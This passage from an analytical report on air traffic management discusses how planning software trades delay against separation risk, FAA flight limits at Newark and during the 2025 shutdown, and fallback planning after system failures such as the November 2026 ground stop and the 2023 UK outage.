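But the tightest spacing adds fewer landings than attempts. When a gap closes too far, the controller usually tells the second aircraft to abandon its approach and try again, which wastes a landing slot. If every infringement ended that way, 42.4 attempts an hour would produce 40.3 landings, and 39.8 attempts would produce 39.6. The tightest spacing would therefore add less than one landing an hour, despite the extra risk. On these assumptions, even if the only goal were to maximise landings, the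 best infringement rate would be about 3%, not 5%.

The assumption that the gaps follow a bell curve is the weakest part of the calculation. Suppose the tool's wind data are wrong for one arrival in 100, and the spread for those arrivals is 20 seconds instead of 6. At the tight setting, the share of gaps below the minimum rises only from 5% to 5.3%, too small a rise to notice. But about 11 gaps in 10,000 are now shorter than 60 seconds, compared with 8 under the old, less precise system. Before using better prediction to land more aircraft, an ANSP should therefore measure how often the prediction fails badly.

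The FAA appears to want to use most of SMART's benefit to reduce delays and handle more traffic. In its fact sheet, the FAA sets a goal of "zero delays at the start of the day" and promises capacity for new airlines, cargo operators and advanced air mobility aircraft, such as air taxis. It doesn't promise to use any of the gain to widen safety margins.

### Writing the goal into software

A person can choose between more landings and wider gaps between aircraft day by day, but engineers who write planning software have to specify how to make that choice in advance. They can tell the software to minimise delay while keeping risk below a fixed limit, or to minimise the sum of delay and weighted risk.

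Suppose a planner can choose among three settings for an airport, with these results on an ordinary day.

| Setting | Delay (minutes) | Expected infringements |
|---|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 2,700 | 1 |
| Medium gaps | 1,500 | 3 |
| Tight gaps | 800 | 7 |

The software chooses medium gaps when it has a limit of three infringements. It also chooses them with a weight of 300, which counts each infringement as 300 minutes of delay, because medium gaps then have the lowest total, at 2,400 minutes, compared with 3,000 for wide gaps and 2,900 for tight gaps.

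The two goals lead to different choices when the weather changes. Suppose every setting produces a tenth as much delay on a quiet day and three times as much on a stormy one, while the expected infringements stay the same.

| Day | Choice with a limit of 3 | Choice with a weight of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Medium | Wide |
| Ordinary | Medium | Medium |
| Stormy | Medium | Tight |

The weight makes the software add safety when this causes little delay and give it up when it would cause a lot. That makes economic sense. But storms are also when pilots deviate, controllers are busiest and risk estimates are least reliable, so they are a bad time to accept more risk. The limit prevents this, but on the quiet day the software uses the whole allowance to save 120 minutes of delay. An ANSP can combine the two by setting a limit of three and applying the weight below it. The software then chooses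 wide gaps on the quiet day and medium gaps on the others.

Setting the weight is difficult because it depends on how often an infringement leads to an accident. Suppose an accident would kill 150 people, the authority values preventing each death at $13 million, and a minute of delay costs $100. If one infringement in 10 million leads to an accident, each infringement costs $195, or about two minutes of delay, and the software should choose tight gaps on an ordinary day. If one in 100,000 does, each costs $19,500, or 195 minutes of delay, and the software should choose medium gaps. Nobody can measure such small probabilities well enough to tell which is right. With a limit, inspectors can check whether the airport keeps to it, but the uncertainty remains because someone still has to justify setting it at three rather than six.

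Either goal can also lead the software to exploit errors in the risk estimate. If it compares thousands of plans and picks the one with the least delay whose estimated risk is just under the limit, it will tend to pick plans whose risk it has underestimated. The software's limit should therefore be lower than the risk the ANSP is prepared to accept.

It should also be clear who chooses these numbers. Regulators approve separation minimums, and ANSPs set sector capacities and airport landing rates. No one is as obviously responsible for a weight inside planning software, and an engineer at the supplier might choose it because the resulting plans look reasonable. An ANSP could treat the weight as one of the safety criteria for the change, have a named manager approve it, and require a new approval whenever anyone alters it. The FAA's fact sheet lists what SMART takes into account but doesn't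 state how it weighs delay against risk, or whether it estimates risk at all.

### Whether safety is ever traded

Officially, nobody makes such trades. The FAA's *Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations on the Use of Navigable Airspace* (2025) cites the US law that requires the agency's head to treat safety and security as "the highest priorities in air commerce". On this view, the ANSP makes the system safe enough and then moves as much traffic as it can within that limit.

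There are good practical reasons for the rule. A tactical controller with two aircraft converging has no time to work out the consequences of a delay, and with a fixed minimum they don't have to. The rule also protects the controller from pressure, because an airline can't argue that its flight is late enough to justify 4 miles instead of 5. Nobody knows the exact chance of an accident, so a person who trades a little safety for punctuality is guessing how much safety they have given up.

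Two safety researchers have argued that people routinely give up some safety to save money, effort or time. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), Jens Rasmussen described work as taking place within three boundaries: financial failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. Managers push the organisation away from financial failure, and staff look for easier ways to work. Both pressures move work towards the safety boundary, and nobody knows exactly where it is until someone crosses it. In *The ETTO Principle* (2009), Erik Hollnagel argued that people constantly trade thoroughness for efficiency because time is limited. A controller who listened to every read-back with full attention and double-checked every height would fall behind. After an accident, investigators often criticise the same shortcuts that let people get through a normal day.

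The Washington collision supports Rasmussen and Hollnagel. The tower relied on visual separation to keep traffic flowing, thousands of close passes ended harmlessly, and no single shift had to decide to accept more risk than the one before. The separation rules also trade some safety for capacity. The FAA allows aircraft to be 2.5 miles apart on some final approaches, where 3 miles would be safer in the narrow sense but fewer aircraft could land. Any target level of safety above zero means accepting some accidents in return for flying. The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, comes close to admitting this in its *Safety Management Manual*, which describes a "safety space" between bankruptcy and catastrophe in which managers balance production against protection.

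The official rule therefore works better as an instruction than as a description of how the limit is set. Controllers and software should treat the limit as fixed during a shift, but the people who set it made a trade-off and should explain it. Rasmussen's account also suggests that overseers should measure the average gap. An ANSP that tracks it each month can see the margin shrinking well before it has enough serious incidents to count. In the runway example with the 10-second spread, letting the average gap shrink from 101 seconds to 91 raises infringements from 0.5% to 5%, but any one shift would still look normal because 95% of the gaps are legal.

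### Newark's scheduling limits

Newark Liberty International Airport, near New York, shows how hard it can be to tell a safety limit from a delay limit. In spring 2025 it had a closed runway, too few controllers and several equipment outages. On 20 May the FAA cut its scheduling limit from a combined 77 arrivals and departures an hour to 56 while the runway was closed and 68 afterwards.

In its interim order, the FAA (2025) gave delay and inconvenience to travellers as the reason for the limits. When it confirmed them in June, in *Operating Limitations at Newark Liberty International Airport, Order Establishing Targeted Scheduling Limits* (2025), it added that they were "in the interest of airspace safety". The numbers stayed the same. The agency noted that no public comment had suggested different numbers, but it didn't explain how it had arrived at its own.

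In September the FAA raised the limit to 72, starting in late October, in its *Operating Limitations at Newark Liberty International Airport* (2025). AVweb's *FAA Extends Northeast ATC Staffing Relief* (2026) reports that the FAA has since extended that limit to 30 October 2027.

| Date of decision | Flights an hour | Certified controllers in the Newark area | Staffing target |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 56, then 68 | 24 | 38 |
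| September 2025 | 72 | 22 | 46 |
| June 2026 | 72 | 28 | 46 |

The limit rose while the number of certified controllers fell from 24 to 22, then stayed the same when the number rose to 28, so the FAA didn't set it by a simple staffing formula. The FAA had other reasons to allow more flights in September: the runway had reopened, the airport's operator described telecommunications improvements, and the area had 26 trainees. The order doesn't show how much each of these factors affected the hourly limit.

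The test for changing the limit refers only to delay. Under the September order, the FAA's Administrator may allow more flights if capacity exists for them "without a significant increase in delays", and may cut the limit further if delays grow substantially. This can be reconciled with a law that puts safety first, because traffic managers protect safety separately by accepting fewer aircraft when a facility is short of controllers, however many are scheduled. If airlines schedule 77 flights in an hour and controllers can take 60, the other 17 wait, and the scheduling limit reduces that queue.

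A long queue pressures managers to accept a few more aircraft, and scheduling fewer flights relieves that pressure. This improves safety, though the FAA did not estimate by how much.

United Airlines, which operates 65% to 70% of Newark's flights by one group's count, asked the FAA to set criteria for returning to 77 flights an hour by summer 2026. El Al wanted adjustments tied to performance. Criteria like these would have let outsiders judge whether the limit was still necessary, but the FAA instead kept its general delay test. It also declined a request to publish each airline's reductions in June, citing business confidentiality. The limit is strict, with a penalty of up to $75,000 for each flight over it by a large airline.

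Delays seem to have improved. NJBIZ reports that the limits, along with better technology and more hiring, contributed to United's best operational summer at Newark. Too much changed at once to credit the limits alone. By June 2026, according to AVweb, only 75% of arrivals were on time, even with five fewer flights an hour than the normal limit.

The FAA has since used the same method at Chicago's O'Hare. It limited the airport to 2,798 flights a day in summer 2026, 9% fewer than the 3,080 that airlines had scheduled, because of concerns about capacity and delays, according to CBS News' *FAA pushes back start of Chicago O'Hare Airport flight reductions to June* (2026). In CBS News' *Flight limitations at O'Hare International Airport gets year extension, FAA announced* (2026), American Airlines said the limits had prevented even greater disruption during a stormy summer. Airlines have a reason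 to welcome a cap on their own flights, because an airline that cuts its schedule alone gives up revenue while its competitors fill the space, and a cap makes them all cut together.

### The flight cuts of November 2025

The FAA gave safety as the main reason for a much larger intervention during the 2025 government shutdown, when controllers worked without pay from 3 October to 12 November. On 7 November it ordered airlines to cut domestic flights at 40 busy airports by 4%, rising to 6% on 11 November, 8% on 13 November and 10% on 14 November. It also restricted commercial space launches to night-time and let understaffed facilities drop optional services, such as practice approaches for small aircraft.

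The FAA froze the flight cuts at 6% on 12 November as staffing recovered, and its *November 14 Addendum* (2025) lowered them to 3%. They ended on 17 November. Mahomet Daily cites flight-tracking data showing more than 10,100 cancellations in the first six days. That total presumably includes flights that airlines would have cancelled anyway because of weather or staff shortages.

The FAA described its evidence in general terms. It had reviewed October's voluntary safety reports, in which users of the system expressed concern about its performance, and had seen signs of "increased stress" in other safety data. Its *Cancellation of Emergency Order* (2025) reported a correlation between staffing and stress on the system. The agency did not give the number of incidents, a measure of stress or the level of risk that would have triggered or ended the cuts.

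Voluntary reports are hard to interpret at such a time, because unpaid, tired controllers may see more dangerous events but may also be more willing to report them, or too exhausted to report at all. The order also doesn't show whether 10% was the right cut in traffic. If conflicts grow with the square of traffic, a 6% cut removes about 12% of them. But if a fifth of the controllers are absent, traffic per controller rises by 25%, and a 6% cut still leaves it 17.5% above normal. The right cut depends on staffing at each facility, but the order set the same percentage for all 40 airports.

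Larsen, Norton and Nadler, three senior House Democrats, wrote to the government asking for that information, including daily controller numbers at each airport for the three weeks before 5 November. Twenty-six Democrats signed the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Democrats Seek Data Behind FAA’s Shutdown Flight Cuts* (2025). Some airline chiefs also pressed officials to justify the cuts, but many airline executives were willing to go along because staff shortages were already disrupting their flights, according to AviationPros' *Some Airline CEOs Pushed Trump Officials to Justify Flight Cuts*.

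The FAA's decision still looks defensible. Lawmakers and investigators had criticised it that year for not acting on its own data before the Washington collision, and it could not have justified waiting for a clear rise in accidents. The Air Current reports that Rick Larsen, one of the first lawmakers to demand more transparency, largely agreed with the reasoning after a briefing on the safety data. His agreement is better evidence for the decision than the order is, because he belonged to the opposition party and had seen more than the public. But the briefing also shows that the FAA had data it could have published, perhaps with names and facilities removed.

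The FAA (2025) ended the cuts on its safety team's recommendation, after reviewing safety trends and a steady fall in "staffing triggers", the alerts a facility issues when it has too few controllers for normal service. These triggers would be a good basis for a public rule on future cuts. The FAA could announce in advance how many triggers at a facility would lead to a cut of a given size, and when the cut would end. The rule would be crude, but airlines could plan for it, and a future administrator would find it harder to order or refuse cuts for political reasons.

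### What Europe rewards

The EU sets targets for its ANSPs under a performance scheme whose current period runs from 2025 to 2029. The delay target is an average of well under a minute of en-route flow management delay per flight. The average is low because most flights have no such delay. If 95% of flights have no delay and 5% wait 10 minutes, the average is half a minute.

The safety target covers how well providers manage safety. Providers answer questions about areas such as safety culture and risk management, authorities check the answers, and each area gets a level from A up to D. Providers must reach level D in risk management and at least level C in every other area. The scheme also monitors losses of separation and runway incursions but sets no EU-wide target for them. This is wise, because a target for reported losses of separation would reward centres whose controllers stopped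 reporting.

However, only delay has automatic financial consequences. Providers can earn a bonus of up to 2% of the year's approved costs for beating their delay target, or pay a penalty for missing it. For a provider with costs of €200 million, the maximum bonus is €4 million. Countries can also leave weather out of the calculation and count only causes such as staffing and capacity. Where they do, a centre with both fog and a shortage of controllers has a financial reason to attribute its delays to the fog.

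The money gives a centre good reasons to hire controllers and buy better prediction tools. It also gives the centre a reason to raise a sector's declared capacity when a new tool arrives, since each extra aircraft it accepts can reduce delay and the scheme doesn't pay it to keep a wider margin. Safety law still applies, and no provider would knowingly risk a collision for 2% of its costs, but the gradual movement that Rasmussen described can happen without anyone knowingly taking such a risk. A regulator could watch for it by asking each centre to publish every increase in sector capacity that followed a new tool beside its delay figure, with the workload and spacing data that justified the increase.

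## When systems fail: fallback, ground stops and withdrawing a tool

A centre that raises a sector's capacity because a new tool helps its controllers also has to plan a fallback, which is an arrangement for carrying on when the tool stops working. Regulation 2017/373 requires European ANSPs to have contingency plans for serious disruptions, whether or not they use AI.

### What has to keep working

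Controllers can lose most of their software and still get airborne aircraft down safely if they can talk to the pilots and know roughly where each aircraft is. Radio matters most, because pilots can report their positions if the radar fails, but controllers can't direct aircraft by radar alone. Chokshi's *Pilots and controllers kept communicating during ground stop of US flights* lists emergency frequencies, text messages and satellite links among the backups, and towers can signal with coloured lights. Flight plans matter next, because they show where each aircraft is due to go. Controllers can manage for a while without conflict alerts, suggested headings or congestion forecasts if there are few enough aircraft.

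The rest of fallback is reducing traffic to that number. The FAA writes in its *Brand New Air Traffic Control System (BNATCS) Fact Sheet* that it slows flights to maintain safety when equipment fails. Managers stop departures first, since an aircraft at its gate can wait safely, and ask neighbouring centres to hold traffic back. The controller must still handle aircraft that are already in the sector or a few minutes from it.

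Suppose a controller can handle 12 aircraft at once unaided and 15 with a tool that finds and solves conflicts, the same 25% gain that DLR reported. Each aircraft spends 15 minutes in the sector, so when the sector is full, one enters and one leaves every minute. If the tool fails, neighbouring sectors need ten minutes to stop the flow, after which the count falls by one a minute. The controller therefore has more than 12 aircraft for about 13 minutes. With 15 aircraft there are also 105 possible pairs to check, 59% more than the 66 pairs with 12. If the centre had kept its limit at 12, losing the tool would not have taken the controller over the unaided limit.

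Even that may be optimistic, because a controller who has been following the tool's solutions may need several minutes to work out what every aircraft is doing and might cope with only nine at first. The centre could keep a second controller ready to take half the sector, or set the limit at 13 instead of 15, but either would reduce the gain that justified buying the tool. How far the centre can safely raise the limit depends largely on how fast it can move aircraft out of the sector, which it can time in a drill.

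Losing a planning tool leaves more time to react, but it can affect the whole country at once. According to NewsChannel 5's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*, the FAA blocks off bad weather in large rectangles, while SMART can show narrow gaps between storms. If SMART stopped while 20 flights were heading for such a gap, traffic managers would have to rely on an ageing forecast or find new routes for all 20. The FAA doesn't appear to have published any backup arrangements for SMART.

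### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

The failure that grounded American flights in November began in the FAA's telecommunications network, which carries controllers' voices to radio antennas and radar data to their screens. L3Harris, a defence contractor, has operated the network since 2002 and is replacing its copper lines with fibre.

On 21 October, an L3Harris technician tried and failed to install a new device at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and suspended the work, Bedford testified, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. The technician returned on Friday 13 November and had trouble again. He didn't know that a fault in the primary fibre line was keeping the device from configuring itself properly. Bedford said the technician "ultimately forced it through", and a flood of messages spread from a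 backup copper line across the network.

The problem started at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which destabilised older equipment. A radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where L3Harris had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier, also seemed to be involved. Radio and radar became unreliable at 17 of the 22 en route centres and at several approach facilities. The Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground* (2026) reports that the problem at times affected both primary and backup lines.

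The FAA stopped departures at around 3:54 p.m. and allowed them again at 8:15 p.m. (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). More than 3,500 aircraft were airborne when the stop began. At least 827 flights had diverted by 7:05 p.m., but Bedford told Congress that aircraft already in the air continued to land safely. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working throughout.

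The Command Center also extended flight plan "drop times" to 240 minutes, according to FOX 4's *Nationwide ground stop affecting passengers at DFW Airport, Love Field*. This presumably kept the centres' computers from deleting the plans of flights waiting to leave, so airlines would not have to refile thousands at once.

To stabilise the network, L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and Amarillo. The FAA turned off a broadcasting function on the devices there and on about 60 similar ones. Airlines took much longer to recover. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* reports that the disruption affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days.

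The ground stop worked as a safety measure because it kept controllers with unreliable equipment from getting more aircraft. It was also crude, since it covered five centres whose equipment had stayed stable. Including them still seems reasonable, because many flights from those regions would have entered affected airspace and nobody yet knew how far the flood would spread. Carr reports in *Could the FAA's AI Rollout be Connected to the National Ground Stop?* that Duffy said that evening that the outage had affected all the centres.

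### Four explanations and the question of SMART

On 1 December, Bedford said the preliminary cause was a bad installation and a bad configuration, which exposed a "design flaw" in the network. Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, quotes him as saying that three elements had to combine at exactly the same time. Duffy told senators on 2 December that the contractor had misconfigured a sound router. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre.

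Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which makes the new device, says the device worked as L3Harris had configured it. According to AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage*, HPE's chief executive added that someone had turned on multicasting, which sends a message to many recipients, though the job didn't require it. Cisco, which made the older routers, has not commented.

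All four accounts could describe the same event. The faulty line might have caused a device with an unnecessary feature switched on to send messages that older routers couldn't handle. The main disagreement is over who should have prevented this, and each company places the fault elsewhere. The FAA's leaders also have a stake, because they are asking Congress for $50 billion to replace old equipment. WSB Radio reported on 1 December that the FAA was still evaluating its analysis, and no final finding had appeared by the time Duffy testified the next day.

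Officials said technicians had installed 68 of these devices without trouble. That record is still consistent, by the 3/*n* rule, with a serious failure in as many as one installation in 23. FedScoop reports that the FAA expects to convert more than 3,600 routers, so even a rate of one in 500 would mean about seven failures.

SMART had gone nationwide three days before the ground stop. On the evening of the stop, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said officials were looking into a possible connection, which officials and ASI have since denied. Duffy said there was none because SMART is not connected to STARS or ERAM, the computer systems controllers use to track aircraft. That supports the denial less than it seems to, because the failure started in the telecommunications network, not in either of those systems.

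The evidence better supports the denial. Engineers traced the flood to devices at two sites, and the network stabilised after L3Harris blocked those devices. L3Harris would benefit from blaming someone else, yet its explanation involves only routers and a telephone circuit. An independent investigator could still find something new, but no public evidence points to SMART.

### Overseeing the contractor

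On 2 December, Duffy asked the Transportation Department's inspector general to investigate how L3Harris had managed the network and to audit the FAA's oversight of the company. The request covers possible breaches of contract, misrepresentation and false claims, according to UA.News' *US transportation secretary seeks investigation into L3Harris after flight halt*. Duffy conceded to senators that oversight should have been far better. *Sources dispute FAA’s account of oversight before nationwide ground stop* (Marsh, 2026) had already reported in November that the FAA's account of that oversight was in dispute.

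Duffy said L3Harris had not handed over its logs of the installation, but the company said FAA officials had been reviewing them at its headquarters since 14 November, according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control*. L3Harris owns and operates the network. Attack of the Fanboy's *What caused the Nov. 13 FAA nationwide ground stop?* reports that when Senator Tammy Duckworth asked whether the contract entitled the government to the logs, Duffy said he had not seen the exact wording but couldn't force L3Harris to provide them because the company owned them.

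An ANSP that buys an AI tool can settle this argument in advance in the contract. The ANSP needs its own copy of the inputs, outputs and model versions, notice before the supplier changes anything, and the ability to switch the tool off without the supplier's help. Duffy has suggested hiring an outside company to monitor L3Harris. That company might have spotted the flood sooner, but this would have helped only if it could block a site itself or immediately reach someone who could.

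Backups need as much scrutiny as the systems they support. In September 2025, two cut fibre cables disabled both the primary and secondary data paths for Dallas's airports, American Airlines said in CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*. The FAA said L3Harris had failed to ensure that the backups worked. In January 2023, contractors caused a nationwide ground stop by deleting files while synchronising the database of pilots' safety notices with its backup, according to The Hill's *FAA identifies contractor involved in outage that cause nationwide ground stop*.

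The FAA intends to keep copper connections running beside the new fibre in its planned replacement network until it has certified the new system, according to ATCA's *FAA Enterprise Network Services (FENS)*. That is sensible, but the two systems can protect each other only if a fault in one can't reach the other, and the November flood spread from a backup copper line.

### The UK in 2023 and Überlingen in 2002

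The UK's flight-planning system failed on 28 August 2023 even though its equipment was working and the data was valid. According to NATS's incident report and the later independent review for the Civil Aviation Authority, NATS's software received a plan that morning for a flight across UK airspace. The route included two waypoints with the same code, one at Deauville in France and the other at Devils Lake in North Dakota. The software confused them, couldn't identify where the flight would leave the UK, and shut itself down to avoid giving controllers wrong data. The backup took over, processed the same plan and shut down too, all within about 20 seconds.

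Controllers had four hours of stored flight plans and could still see and talk to aircraft, so separation continued normally. But staff could enter only about 60 new plans an hour by hand, far fewer than the software handled, so NATS had to restrict traffic. The engineer who could do a full restart was on call at home and took about an hour and a half to arrive. More than 700,000 passengers had flights delayed or cancelled. It would have been much better for the software to reject that one plan and flag it for a person to check than to stop altogether.

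A learned model would probably have the opposite fault and return a prediction even for a route with an impossible jump to North Dakota. It needs a separate check that rejects such routes. A second copy of the same model would be no more useful as a backup than NATS's duplicate system was.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. According to the German investigators' report, the Zurich centre was carrying out maintenance on its radar system and telephone lines. Nobody had told the controller that the visual conflict alert was unavailable. He was working two positions alone while his colleague rested, and he was busy at the second screen with a late arrival at another airport.

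A controller at Karlsruhe saw the conflict on his own system and tried repeatedly to phone Zurich, but couldn't get through. The Zurich controller noticed it about 43 seconds before the collision and told the Russian crew to descend. Their onboard system then issued an instruction to climb, but they followed the controller, while the cargo jet's crew followed their own system's instruction to descend. An alert sounded in Zurich 32 seconds before impact, but nobody there reported hearing it.

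Zurich's one precaution was to raise the separation minimum from 5 to 7 nautical miles during the work. Traffic was already light, so reducing it further would have helped little. The centre needed to keep a second controller at the screens, keep a phone line working and tell both controllers what was unavailable. The shutdown of the UK software caused enormous delays, but everyone knew the software was down.

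### A rule for withdrawing a tool

A person in the middle of a failing job has reasons to keep going. The technician in Arkansas had already failed once, and none of the public accounts mentions a rule for when he had to stop. A simple rule might have required him to restore the old connection and leave if the device didn't configure itself within 30 minutes. An ANSP needs to write a similar rule for an AI tool before anyone depends on the tool. The example below is for the heading tool.

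| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | One suggestion that would have caused a loss of separation; radar data more than 15 seconds old; failure of the software that monitors the tool |
| Authority | The supervisor on duty, without asking the supplier or a senior manager |
| Way back | Hide the suggestions, tell every controller, lower the sector's limit from 15 aircraft to 12 and bring in a second controller |
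| Return to service | Engineers find the cause and test the repair; a safety manager approves a restart in one sector during light traffic |
| Practice | Each controller handles an unannounced failure in busy simulated traffic twice a year |

The drift thresholds for an arrival predictor could serve as triggers in the same way. But the order of the steps has to depend on the fault, because the controller's work increases suddenly when a tool is switched off. If the tool is slowly becoming less accurate, the supervisor should cut traffic first and switch the tool off once the sector is down to 12 aircraft. If it is suggesting dangerous turns, the supervisor should hide the suggestions at once, even though the controller will be overloaded for some minutes.

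Sensitive triggers will sometimes withdraw a tool that is working properly. In the sector above, that would cut the flow from 60 aircraft an hour to 48, so a two-hour false alarm would delay or reroute 24 flights. The centre could probably tolerate this once a month, and controllers would get some practice with live traffic. Planned switch-offs on quiet nights disrupt fewer flights and test whether the procedure works, but only a simulator can safely test whether controllers can manage with 15 aircraft on the screen.

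No ANSP, including Maastricht, appears to have published a rule like this for an AI tool. ANSPs have internal contingency procedures and good security reasons to keep some details private, but they could publish the triggers, the decision-maker's job title and the size of the traffic cut without helping an attacker much.
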